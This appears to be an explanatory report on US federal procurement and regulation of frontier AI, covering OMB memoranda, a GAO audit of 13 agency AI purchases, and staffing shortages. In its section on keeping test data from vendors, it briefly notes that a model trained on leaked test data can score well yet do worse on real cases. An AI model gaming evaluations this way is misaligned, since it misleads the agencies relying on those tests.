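# Whether governments can be smart buyers and regulators of frontier AI

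## What does a government need to know to buy or regulate frontier AI well?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train them. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments deal with these companies as both customers and regulators. As customers, they buy and use AI. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of it from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. As regulators, governments try to find out what a new model can do and whether it is safe to release. In both roles, officials have to judge a product that its maker understands far better, so a government has to decide how much of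 that expertise it needs on its own staff.

A few terms come up constantly. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model. Developers run evaluations, as do some government institutes and a few outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving certain kinds of help, such as training it to refuse questions about building weapons or filtering its inputs and outputs. Customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word document is about 4,000 tokens. They pay for the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

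On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one does in federal law, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations or contracts, under the text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order does not change any statute, which only Congress can do, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

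Agencies complied quickly. By the day after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had retitled its 2017 AI topic page *Super intelligence*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, lists its AI deals on a page titled *Buy SI*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for evaluating advanced models, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out that researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The official wording can therefore mislead, since an agency that buys "SI" may be buying an ordinary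 chatbot.

### The smart buyer

A smart buyer has enough in-house expertise to say what it needs, judge offers, check what is delivered and walk away. A county that pays a firm to resurface a road doesn't need its own paving crew, but it does need an inspector who knows what angle the surface should slope at and how high it should stand above the ground. In *18F*, a blog post about a former federal software team, mgwalker (2025) argues that an inspector without that knowledge can't tell whether the firm did the job properly.

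The term "smart buyer" comes from the study of public contracting. In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Donald Kettl (2016) said a smart buyer specifies clearly what to buy, chooses good suppliers and monitors quality. He drew the model from well-run private companies but showed that companies also fail at it, citing nearly 30 carmakers that had recalled vehicles because of airbags they had bought from one supplier, Takata.

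Steven Kelman, a former head of federal procurement policy, argued in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a government buying computers or job training does not need to know how to produce them. He said it does need to know how to specify requirements, pick the right supplier and administer the contract, which are different skills from the producer's. The National Research Council's *Outsourcing Management Functions for the Acquisition of Federal Facilities* (2000) applied much the same idea to buildings under the name "smart owner". The Council concluded that agencies could hire firms even to manage their building projects, provided that they kept enough expertise in-house to oversee those firms, as Government Executive's *Agencies turn to contractors to acquire new buildings* (2001) reported.

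Kelman's distinction between making and buying is harder to maintain for frontier AI. Inspecting a road takes much less expertise than building one, but testing a model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour takes many of the skills used to develop it. Testers need to write software that runs the model through thousands of tasks, understand how training shapes its answers, and draw out abilities that a casual user would miss. A government that can manage without a data centre full of chips may still need people whom a frontier developer would want to hire.

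### The buyer's work and the regulator's

Before buying, officials specify what they need by turning a problem ("claims take too long") into requirements that a supplier can meet or miss. They compare offers on quality, running costs and the treatment of data, and test the likely winners, preferably on material from their own work. After signing the contract, they monitor what the supplier delivers. They stop using the product when the contract ends, or sooner if it disappoints. In January 2023, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials told GAO that the tool was not enough of an improvement on what they already had to justify the extra cost.

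A mistake in specifying what to buy affects every later step. Kettl's testimony described US Investigative Services, a company that ran background checks on federal employees. The government based part of the company's pay on the number of clearances it approved, which rewarded haste, and investigators later found that the company had certified unfinished checks as complete. A government buying AI could make the same mistake by paying for the number of cases a model processes without measuring how many it gets right.

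A regulator has no contract to rely on. It must first set a threshold at which a model or developer falls under its rules. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that, under a US order of June 2026, the National Security Agency is to decide which new models count as frontier models, using a secret benchmark it develops with the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury. The scheme is voluntary for developers, but the benchmark still has to be right. If the threshold is too low, officials have to deal with too many harmless models, and if it is too high, a dangerous one gets through. It also has to be updated as models improve, or it will no longer distinguish frontier models from the rest. Once the threshold is set, the regulator has to obtain information (test results, incident reports, access to the model itself), verify it, and then act,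 for example by demanding stronger safeguards or delaying a release.

Government buyers and regulators need many of the same technical skills. Both have to turn what they want or worry about into something measurable, whether a purchasing requirement or a regulatory threshold. Both have to design and run evaluations without relying on the developer. They also have to read the developer's own results critically, checking which version of the model was tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how many attempts each task allowed. They have to repeat this work after an update. An engineer who can do this for a purchasing office could do most of it for a regulator. But a buyer also has to know its own mission and budget, while a regulator needs legal powers and evidence that will hold up if the company challenges it. A buyer can also switch to a competitor, whereas a regulator that finds one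 company's model dangerous still has to deal with that model.

### Why frontier models are harder to buy than earlier software

Frontier models are, in a sense, off-the-shelf goods, because an agency can buy much the same service as a bank or a university. Kettl thought buying off the shelf was the easy case because the products and their prices are more transparent, but frontier models offer very little of that transparency.

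One difficulty is that the product keeps changing after purchase. Older software came in versions, and a cautious customer could keep running the version it had tested. A frontier model usually runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and the supplier can alter or replace it mid-contract. GAO found that developers continually update their products and that agencies mostly buy AI as a service. It also warned of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Ordinary procurement relies mainly on acceptance testing at delivery, and for frontier AI those tests lose their value within months.

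Frontier AI is hard to test because it has so many uses. An inspector can check a payroll system one function at a time, but a single frontier model may summarise a policy memo, write code and sort benefit claims, and a good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

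An inspector also cannot predict how a frontier model will behave by reading its code. Programmers write out the rules of a tax calculator line by line, and a patient reviewer can follow them. Training a frontier model produces an enormous set of numbers, and nobody, including the developer's own engineers, can tell from those numbers how the model will answer a given question. They have to run the model to find out. Having a third party hold a copy of the source code, a traditional protection for software customers, would therefore do little good here.

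Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites, so universities and public laboratories now produce few of them. In late November 2026, GSA listed offers from five AI companies. Most of the people who know how to train and probe the models work for the companies that make them, and officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said access to data scientists and software engineers was a problem. mgwalker traces the shortage to the spread of software through government after agencies had already shed much of their technical expertise, which meant that staff never had an older generation of in-house experts to learn from.

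The price is harder to predict than it looks because the bill depends on use. Two of the five companies on GSA's list offer agencies a percentage discount on tokens, which lowers the rate but does not set the total cost. GSA advises buyers to set usage limits and review consumption regularly because costs can grow quickly.

Good rules can partly make up for a shortage of experts. In Kelman's account, procurement rules record what an organisation has learned from recurring situations; nobody would want an aircraft mechanic to decide afresh each time which parts to check. But rules work badly in cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. Few situations involving frontier models have recurred for long enough to teach buyers much, and GAO found that four large buyers, including the Department of Defense, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. A checklist can still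 help an official with no technical training ask a vendor how it tested its model, but judging the answer takes someone who knows the subject.

### Information asymmetry and lock-in

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other about what is being sold. When the seller knows more, it can overstate quality at little risk. A buyer that cannot tell a good product from a poor one relies on reputation or price, so a supplier with a better product gets less reward for it than it should.

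American procurement law has dealt for decades with sellers who know more about their costs than the government does. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, as Kelman describes it, set rules for bidders' disclosure of their costs, so that officials could bargain over prices and take legal action against firms whose figures were not accurate, current and complete. Disclosure works for costs because firms record them in their ledgers. An agency buying a frontier model mostly lacks knowledge about the model's behaviour, such as which tasks it fails at, how easily a determined user can get round its safeguards, and what the developer's internal tests found. Disclosure can give the agency what the company knows, but the company doesn't know some of this either, and only more testing can reveal it. Regulators face a worse version of this gap, because the firm that wants to release a model is often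 also their main source of evidence about it.

Lock-in is a buyer's inability to change supplier without high cost or disruption. It can be technical, as when an agency builds its software and staff habits around one product, or it can come from the contract. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they could not share a damage-assessment model's output with other federal and state bodies because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. Agencies can best prevent such problems before they sign, while the supplier still wants the business. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in its current memorandum on AI purchases, tells agencies to address lock-in in their contract terms.

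Frontier models are in one respect easier to swap than a payroll system, because they take instructions in plain language. Instructions written for one model will usually run on another, though the results may differ enough to need new testing. USAi, a GSA platform, takes advantage of this by letting agencies use and compare models from several developers. A senior GSA official advised agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista, comparing the present market to that of the early search engines.

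Lock-in can also develop more slowly, through the loss of expert staff. Kettl warned that if a government relies too heavily on contractors for long-term missions, its own capacity to support those missions could erode. An agency that had lost the staff who could test a rival's AI model would no longer be able to tell whether switching was worth the trouble. It would then stay with its current vendor and have even less reason to hire such staff.

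### Four tests

A government is a smart buyer if it can state what it wants, check independently what it gets, notice a change, and refuse. With small adjustments, these four tests also apply to a regulator.

A government can state what it wants if its officials wrote the requirement before the vendor's demonstration, in terms that a product could fail to meet. GSA once bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot for which GSA had set no requirement. The chatbot may have been useful, but GSA had nothing to measure it against. For a regulator, the equivalent of a requirement is a threshold that officials can define and defend.

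Independent checking means that the government's own staff, or evaluators who do not answer to the developer, run tests on material the developer has not seen. Being able to find the gaps in a developer's report is also useful, but it is not independent checking. To notice a change, someone has to repeat the same tests after the purchase and compare the results with the old ones. GSA has begun to do this on USAi, partly to find out whether new versions of a model justify their often much higher prices.

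To refuse a supplier's terms, a government buyer needs an alternative or a willingness to go without. The Army considered both for the AI targeting software in its planned XM-30 infantry combat vehicle. The proposals it received had licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Officials told GAO that the Army rejected the terms and looked for a cheaper form of licence. A regulator refuses by delaying or restricting a release, which requires legal power and evidence strong enough that officials would be prepared to use that power.

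## What do US federal rules ask agencies to do when they buy AI?

Most US agencies that buy AI must follow three memoranda from OMB. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-26-04 adds requirements for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots. OMB can replace any of the three without going to Congress, as it did with earlier memoranda in 2025.

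### How the current rules came about

The Biden administration issued two memoranda in 2024, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. They were withdrawn as a result of Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order directed OMB to revise both memoranda, according to two notes by the law firm Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) and *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Within days of returning to office that month, Trump also revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this revocation did not address what agencies had already done under that order.

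The instruction to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 left both memoranda in place until OMB issued replacements on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) does the same to M-24-18.

M-25-22 ended the old purchasing rules immediately, but its own rules apply only from 30 September 2025, 180 days later. They cover contracts for which the agency invited offers on or after that date, and older contracts that the agency renews after it. On a plain reading, an agency that invited offers in the summer of 2025 worked under neither the old contract terms nor the new ones.

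The administration presented the new memoranda as a break with the past. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". But legal experts thought the memoranda built on themes from earlier administrations, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*.

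OMB issued M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to carry out Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump had signed that July. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

It was still the latest AI memorandum on OMB's list on 9 July 2026. Later memoranda dealt with other matters, though two affect AI purchases indirectly. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) required agencies' chief information officers to report monthly until October 2026, unless OMB extended the requirement. Under M-26-12, issued in April, agencies are to give priority to commercial products, as ExecutiveGov reported. Departments were still applying M-25-21 in August and M-26-04 in October, so all three AI memoranda appear to remain in force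 in December 2026.

None of the three binds agencies buying AI for national security systems. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products that merely contain AI. Word-processing software that suggests corrections, for example, is probably exempt unless the agency buys it mainly for its AI. Vendors now build frontier models into ordinary office software, so an agency can acquire such a model without M-25-22 applying. M-26-04 partly closes this gap by requiring agencies to ask how the vendor developed and runs any LLM inside a larger product.

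### Buying AI under M-25-22

M-25-22 covers an AI purchase from the first statement of need to the end of the contract. The table separates what OMB requires from what it only recommends.

| Phase | Agencies must | Agencies should, or might consider |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Have a procedure for convening a team from several disciplines; identify foreseeable uses and risks | Match the team's time and resources to the purchase |
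| Market research | No separate requirement | Look beyond the usual suppliers; see products work in realistic conditions; specify results instead of methods |
| Inviting offers | Tell vendors about likely high-impact uses, when practicable; include terms on intellectual property and data | Ask for offers that reduce lock-in |
| Selection and award | Test the products on offer, as far as practicable; include terms on data, privacy, lock-in and monitoring | Ask for notice of new features; set standards that new versions have to meet |
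| Running the contract | Authorise the system before use; oversee its performance | Review its value periodically; decide in advance what would justify stopping |
| Closing the contract | No separate requirement | Settle continuing access to data and the transfer of anything the agency needs |

The team is supposed to supply the expertise that a contracting officer lacks. OMB's list of likely members covers acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting, data, law and programme evaluation, plus other areas "as necessary". It does not mention anyone who tests AI models. An agency could fill every role on the list and still have nobody who can tell whether a vendor's demonstration was representative.

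When agencies do market research, OMB strongly encourages them to specify the result they want and leave the method to the vendor. An agency might ask for a tool that missorts fewer than 2 percent of incoming letters, without prescribing a type of model. It would then agree with the vendor on how to measure the errors. OMB warns that staff should expect to monitor such contracts more actively, and that agencies must check whether any metric they reward matches the outcome they care about. For example, paying the background-check company by the number of clearances did not reward careful checks.

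The firmest requirements concern the contract, which must permanently bar the vendor from using non-public government data, or the AI's output, to train commercial models unless the agency explicitly agrees. The contract must also set out who owns what, which matters most when a vendor uses agency data to adapt a model. To limit lock-in, the agency can demand portable data and models, rights to code the vendor writes under the contract, help switching to a new vendor, and transparent prices. OMB also suggests favouring vendors that don't use minimum-spend requirements or exclusive discounts.

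After the award, the vendor must give the agency enough access and time to evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter. The contract must describe the vendor's own testing and cannot stop officials from sharing the results within the agency. If the vendor changes the model mid-contract, OMB only encourages agencies to require that the new version meet performance standards or that the vendor go back to the old one. Agencies need only consider asking for advance notice of new features "where relevant".

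Many of the requirements also carry qualifications. For example, agencies must test competing products "to the greatest extent practicable". That qualification is reasonable for a small purchase, but an agency with nobody who can test a model could plausibly decide that testing was not practicable.

### High-impact AI

OMB asks most of agencies when the AI is "high-impact". Under OMB's definition in M-25-21, this means that its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

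- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on how it is used. The same LLM can be high-impact when an office uses it to recommend refusing a disability claim, but low-impact when it tidies up meeting notes. OMB lists 15 groups of uses it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding benefit claims. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition has to give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons.

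Agencies must follow at least seven practices for each high-impact use of AI. Before deployment, the agency must test the AI and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the AI must review the assessment. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the AI and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight, timely human review for people affected by a decision, and a way for users and the public to comment. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

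Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on the words "a principal basis". OMB's wording has not been consistent. A footnote in M-25-22 refers to AI output that serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, which would cover fewer cases, though the footnote also defers to M-25-21 for the meaning. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a human make the final decision does not by itself exempt it.

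The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interpreted the phrase "principal basis" for hiring in a memo of 27 August 2026. OPM generally does not treat an AI output as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently checks the applicant's records and the reasoning before adopting it, but does if the official merely ratifies it, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. On this reading, an AI tool that summarises applications can be high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on how carefully staff read the files.

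OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, thought agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Gabe Menchaca of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said in Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) that agencies tend to wait for OPM's permission even when they are free to experiment, so the guidance would probably help. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that influential tools would escape the high-impact label. The worry seems justified for any office with a backlog, because independent review takes up time the AI is supposed to save, and an outsider can't easily tell a careful review from a quick click on "approve".

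### Keeping the test data from the vendor

M-25-22 requires an agency that evaluates AI independently to use data it has defined itself. OMB adds that the vendor should not have access to this data, and that the data should be as close as possible to what the system will process in use. A vendor that has seen the test data can train its model to pass the test, and the model may then score well but do worse on real cases. OMB also describes this danger in M-25-21.

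Yet M-25-21 permits a testing method that undermines this rule. An agency without access to a model's code or data, as is usual for buyers of frontier models, must find another way to test the model before a high-impact use. One of the methods OMB suggests is to give the evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency that did this could meet the testing requirement in M-25-21 while ignoring the advice in M-25-22.

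OMB's other suggestion, asking the AI service questions and observing the answers, reconciles the two memoranda better. The agency keeps the correct answers and grades the responses itself. Its questions still reach the vendor's computers unless the model runs on the agency's own systems, an option M-25-22 asks agencies to consider. Otherwise, the agency has to rely on a contract term that bars the vendor from keeping the questions, and has to replace them from time to time.

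### Judging whether a model is "unbiased"

Executive Order 14319 sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for LLMs that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The example does not appear in OMB's version of the principles in M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*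 (2025).

Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask how the developer trained the model to be factual, what standing instructions it gives the model, and what its filters block. It can also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. One method is to give the model paired prompts on political topics, such as requests for a short speech praising a Democratic senator and another praising a Republican one, and compare the warmth and length of the responses. Kraus (2025) noted in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*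 that the agency can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the rules of other governments, including those of US states.

OMB gives agencies little help in judging the answers. It sets no pass mark, names no test and does not define what counts as a dogma. An agency must obtain "sufficient information from the vendor" to determine whether the model complies, and must decide for itself how much is sufficient. Even with a good test, part of the neutrality principle would be hard to judge because it concerns the developer's intentions. Pairs of prompts can show that a model treats two senators differently, but the difference may be an unintended result of its training data.

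The judgement therefore rests mostly on what the vendor provides. The developer writes the policy and the card, and runs any bias tests that an agency may request. Many agencies buy through a reseller, which may know little about the model, and OMB acknowledges that what these agencies learn will then depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The main independent evidence comes from the agency's own tests under M-25-22 and from its staff, because agencies must set up a process for them to report answers that violate the principles. These reports arrive only once the model is in use, and they miss errors that staff don't notice.

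OMB's approach has advantages for both vendors and agencies. Developers already produce many of these documents, and OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training produces. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular LLM and only requires information about how the vendor builds, trains and modifies the model. Agencies gain some leverage because OMB tells them to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

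In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for buying "unbiased" AI, which its components can adapt. The guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. An official still has to decide what counts as a violation. GSA mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from its contract clause after several commenters objected, but reserved the right to run automated tests for bias and truthfulness, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Such tests would let the government check a vendor's claims directly, if it has people who can design them.

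### Example: a chatbot for benefit claims

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, checks whether their documents are complete and recommends a decision to a caseworker. The project begins with an experienced claims officer, who knows which mistakes do the most harm. Telling a claimant the wrong deadline, for example, is much worse than writing a clumsy sentence, because it may cost them months of payments. The claims officer and a product manager turn this knowledge into requirements, such as a maximum rate of wrong deadlines.

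A lawyer and the chief AI officer's staff then decide whether the use is high-impact. A chatbot that only gave office opening hours would almost certainly not be. But this one recommends decisions on benefits, a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact whenever the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The agency could borrow OPM's reasoning and argue that its caseworkers review every file independently, but it would need someone who understands the office's daily work to judge whether they do.

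For market research, an agency needs an engineer who follows the AI industry. Two products may be the same frontier model sold under different brands and at different prices, and a demonstration may look good only because the vendor chose the questions. When the agency invites offers, a contracting officer writes the terms with an intellectual property lawyer and a privacy official. A data engineer specifies the format in which the agency will get its records back, since other systems may not be able to read data that a vendor calls "portable".

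Testing takes the widest mix of skills. Caseworkers choose past claims and agree on the right answers. A statistician makes sure the sample includes enough rare but serious cases, such as claimants who have just lost a spouse. An engineer who has evaluated models before asks each question several times, because the answers can vary, and records which model version gave them. A security specialist keeps the correct answers away from the vendor and removes personal details from the questions.

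To follow M-26-04, the agency needs someone who can read a model card critically and notice, for example, that its scores come from an earlier version of the model. OMB suggests that LLMs serving the public may call for extra documents. For a benefits chatbot, truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality, since people will ask it far more questions about deadlines than about politics. If the agency wants to test neutrality, a survey researcher would know how to write pairs of questions that differ only in their political content.

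The impact assessment requires a second qualified person, because the reviewer cannot have worked on the chatbot's development. A specialist in administrative law ensures that claimants can appeal to a human, and a trainer shows caseworkers when to distrust a recommendation. Once the chatbot is running, the engineer and the statistician repeat the tests whenever the model changes, provided the contract requires the vendor to tell them. A budget analyst compares the bills with the time saved. If the results fall below the level at which the agency planned to stop, a senior official must be willing to end the contract, and the data engineer must retrieve the records.

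## Do agencies have the staff to specify AI and judge vendors' offers?

The benefits chatbot in that example needs more than a dozen kinds of specialist. The five agencies GAO interviewed for its April 2026 audit would struggle to assemble such a team. Officials at all five said they had too little access to technical experts, and the right experts might have prevented problems with several of the purchases.

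### GAO's audit of 13 purchases

GAO studied 13 AI purchases: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. They also included the Commerce Department, mainly for NIST's government-wide work on AI, but examined none of its purchases.

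GAO picked the 13 for variety. Some were commercial products and others were custom-built. Some were at an early stage and others were close to being retired. Several affected decisions about individual citizens. GAO acknowledges that its findings from this sample can't be generalised to the rest of the government. The sample can show how a purchase goes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

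The agencies' unanimity about experts also calls for some caution. GAO started from the problems that a majority of the five agencies had raised, grouped the most common ones into six areas, and then verified that all five agencies had them. Some officials may have agreed that they were short of data scientists without having thought it worth mentioning. The six areas are:

- access to experts, such as data scientists and software engineers
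- rights to data and intellectual property
- slow procurement procedures
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before and after the purchase
- prices and total cost

More technical staff would help with most of these problems because they could write the requirements, design the tests and question the price. They would do less to fix slow procedures. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. They said that agencies are no longer buying innovation at that pace.

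### Where the purchases went wrong

VA's Automated Decision Support system uses several kinds of AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims. VA officials told GAO that their limited technical expertise had made it hard to set effective evaluation factors, the criteria an agency uses to score competing offers. "Accuracy", for example, is little use as a criterion until the agency has decided which documents the system must read, what counts as an error and which errors matter most. The officials concluded that they needed technical experts to take part in choosing the vendor.

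The shortage also slowed work after agencies awarded contracts. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rely on experts to oversee the vendor of a tool that looks for unusual network activity. The officials reported that trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity specialists caused delays.

Maven is a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in satellite and aerial imagery. The Defense Department was in a hurry and first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later found that they could not make vendors deliver weekly, as they needed, because the contracts did not clearly require it. The officials are now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts.

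Maven's managers have since become better buyers. They brought in computer scientists, software engineers and testing officials, and tried out several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger contracts. Even so, after a two-day meeting about data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, they said they needed more training on the subject. The managers could learn from their mistakes because they kept buying the same kind of product, but an agency that buys one claims system may not get a second attempt for years.

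The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lacked data rights for its damage-assessment model, and an engineer alone could not have secured them. FEMA needed someone who knew that states would want the output, and a lawyer who could turn that into a contract term. FEMA's staff also noticed that the model had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions that looked unlike its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for 12 more months. By February 2026 it had retired the model.

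FEMA made a related mistake with a generative AI tool to help local communities write disaster plans. To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought the tool through an existing contract, whose terms did not allow the agency to require testing after the award. It has retired that tool too.

The Army did better when it rejected licence fees of more than $500 million a year for its XM-30 combat vehicle. Recognising that such a fee is very high takes no background in machine learning, but working out a fair price is harder. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure needed to keep using it.

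VA's decision to retire its suicide-risk tool before it went into production also looks like good buying. But officials did not record what they had learned, even though VA has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing veteran suicide. The next team would have to find out for itself where the first tool fell short.

GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA require their staff to record such lessons and share them with other agencies. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO's page on the audit lists all four recommendations as open.

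### What carries over to frontier models

Nine of the 13 purchases do not involve generative AI. They include facial comparison at airports, software that detects seizures, and the systems for damage assessment and targeting. The other four are a Defense Department chatbot, FEMA's planning tool, a chatbot for GSA's building maintenance staff, and USAi. Only USAi is clearly a purchase of frontier models. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, but GAO did not examine these in the same depth. The agreements are largely exempt from federal procurement regulations, and GAO has warned that this type of agreement can reduce accountability and transparency.

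The lessons about contracts apply almost unchanged to chatbots. An agency can forget to secure the right to share a chatbot's records just as easily as the right to share a damage map. It also needs enforceable requirements, whatever kind of model it buys.

An inspector can visit a house to see whether a damage-assessment model was right, but there is often no single correct answer to check a frontier model against. Maven's staff can ask a vendor to improve a model for their own imagery, but a civilian office that rents a general-purpose model is a less important customer and mostly gets what everyone else gets. But its staff can try several frontier models in an afternoon, which was rarely possible with custom-built systems. An office with one good engineer and a set of old cases could learn a lot before inviting offers.

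Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample thought the quality of the vendor's services affected results more than the algorithm did. This may well be true of a targeting system that needs constant adjustment, but it is less convincing for an agency that buys only access to a frontier model, because the model is most of what it pays for.

### Hiring AI experts and losing them

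GAO's sample of contracts ends in February 2025, so the difficulties with Maven's early contracts and the suicide-risk tool predate most of that year's cuts to the federal workforce. The Biden administration had already tried to address the shortage through the National AI Talent Surge, a hiring drive launched by its October 2023 executive order on AI. Applications to the participating technology programmes rose by an average of 288 percent in the following month. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly and about 20 more through those programmes, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

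In July 2024, the White House said agencies had hired more than 200 AI experts, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. By October, it put the total at 250, according to Lawfare. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 people by September 2025. They also told the AI and Tech Talent Task Force that they currently needed over 350 more professionals.

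These totals overstate how many people could test a model. The Task Force counted "AI and AI-enabling" staff, a category that included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as data scientists. Agencies also need some of these other staff to buy AI, but an agency could have hired several of them and still had nobody to run an evaluation.

Compliance with the rules on AI talent was also a poor measure of capacity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the responsible agencies had fully implemented all 13 management and talent requirements it checked. These included setting up the Task Force, which an administration can do without hiring any engineers.

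The Trump administration fired most of the more than 200 AI experts its predecessor had recruited, according to former officials cited in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). The Independent reported that Angelica Quirarte, a former recruiter who said she had helped to hire about 250 experts, estimated that only about 10 percent remained. Her estimate is not an official count, but it fits the other officials' accounts.

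GSA also closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy, in March 2025, and about 90 people lost their jobs. Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology services, told staff in a 1 am email that the office was "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). He also cited an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting". 18F had worked on about 450 projects in its first ten years, including a redesign of the Justice Department's website on disability rights law.

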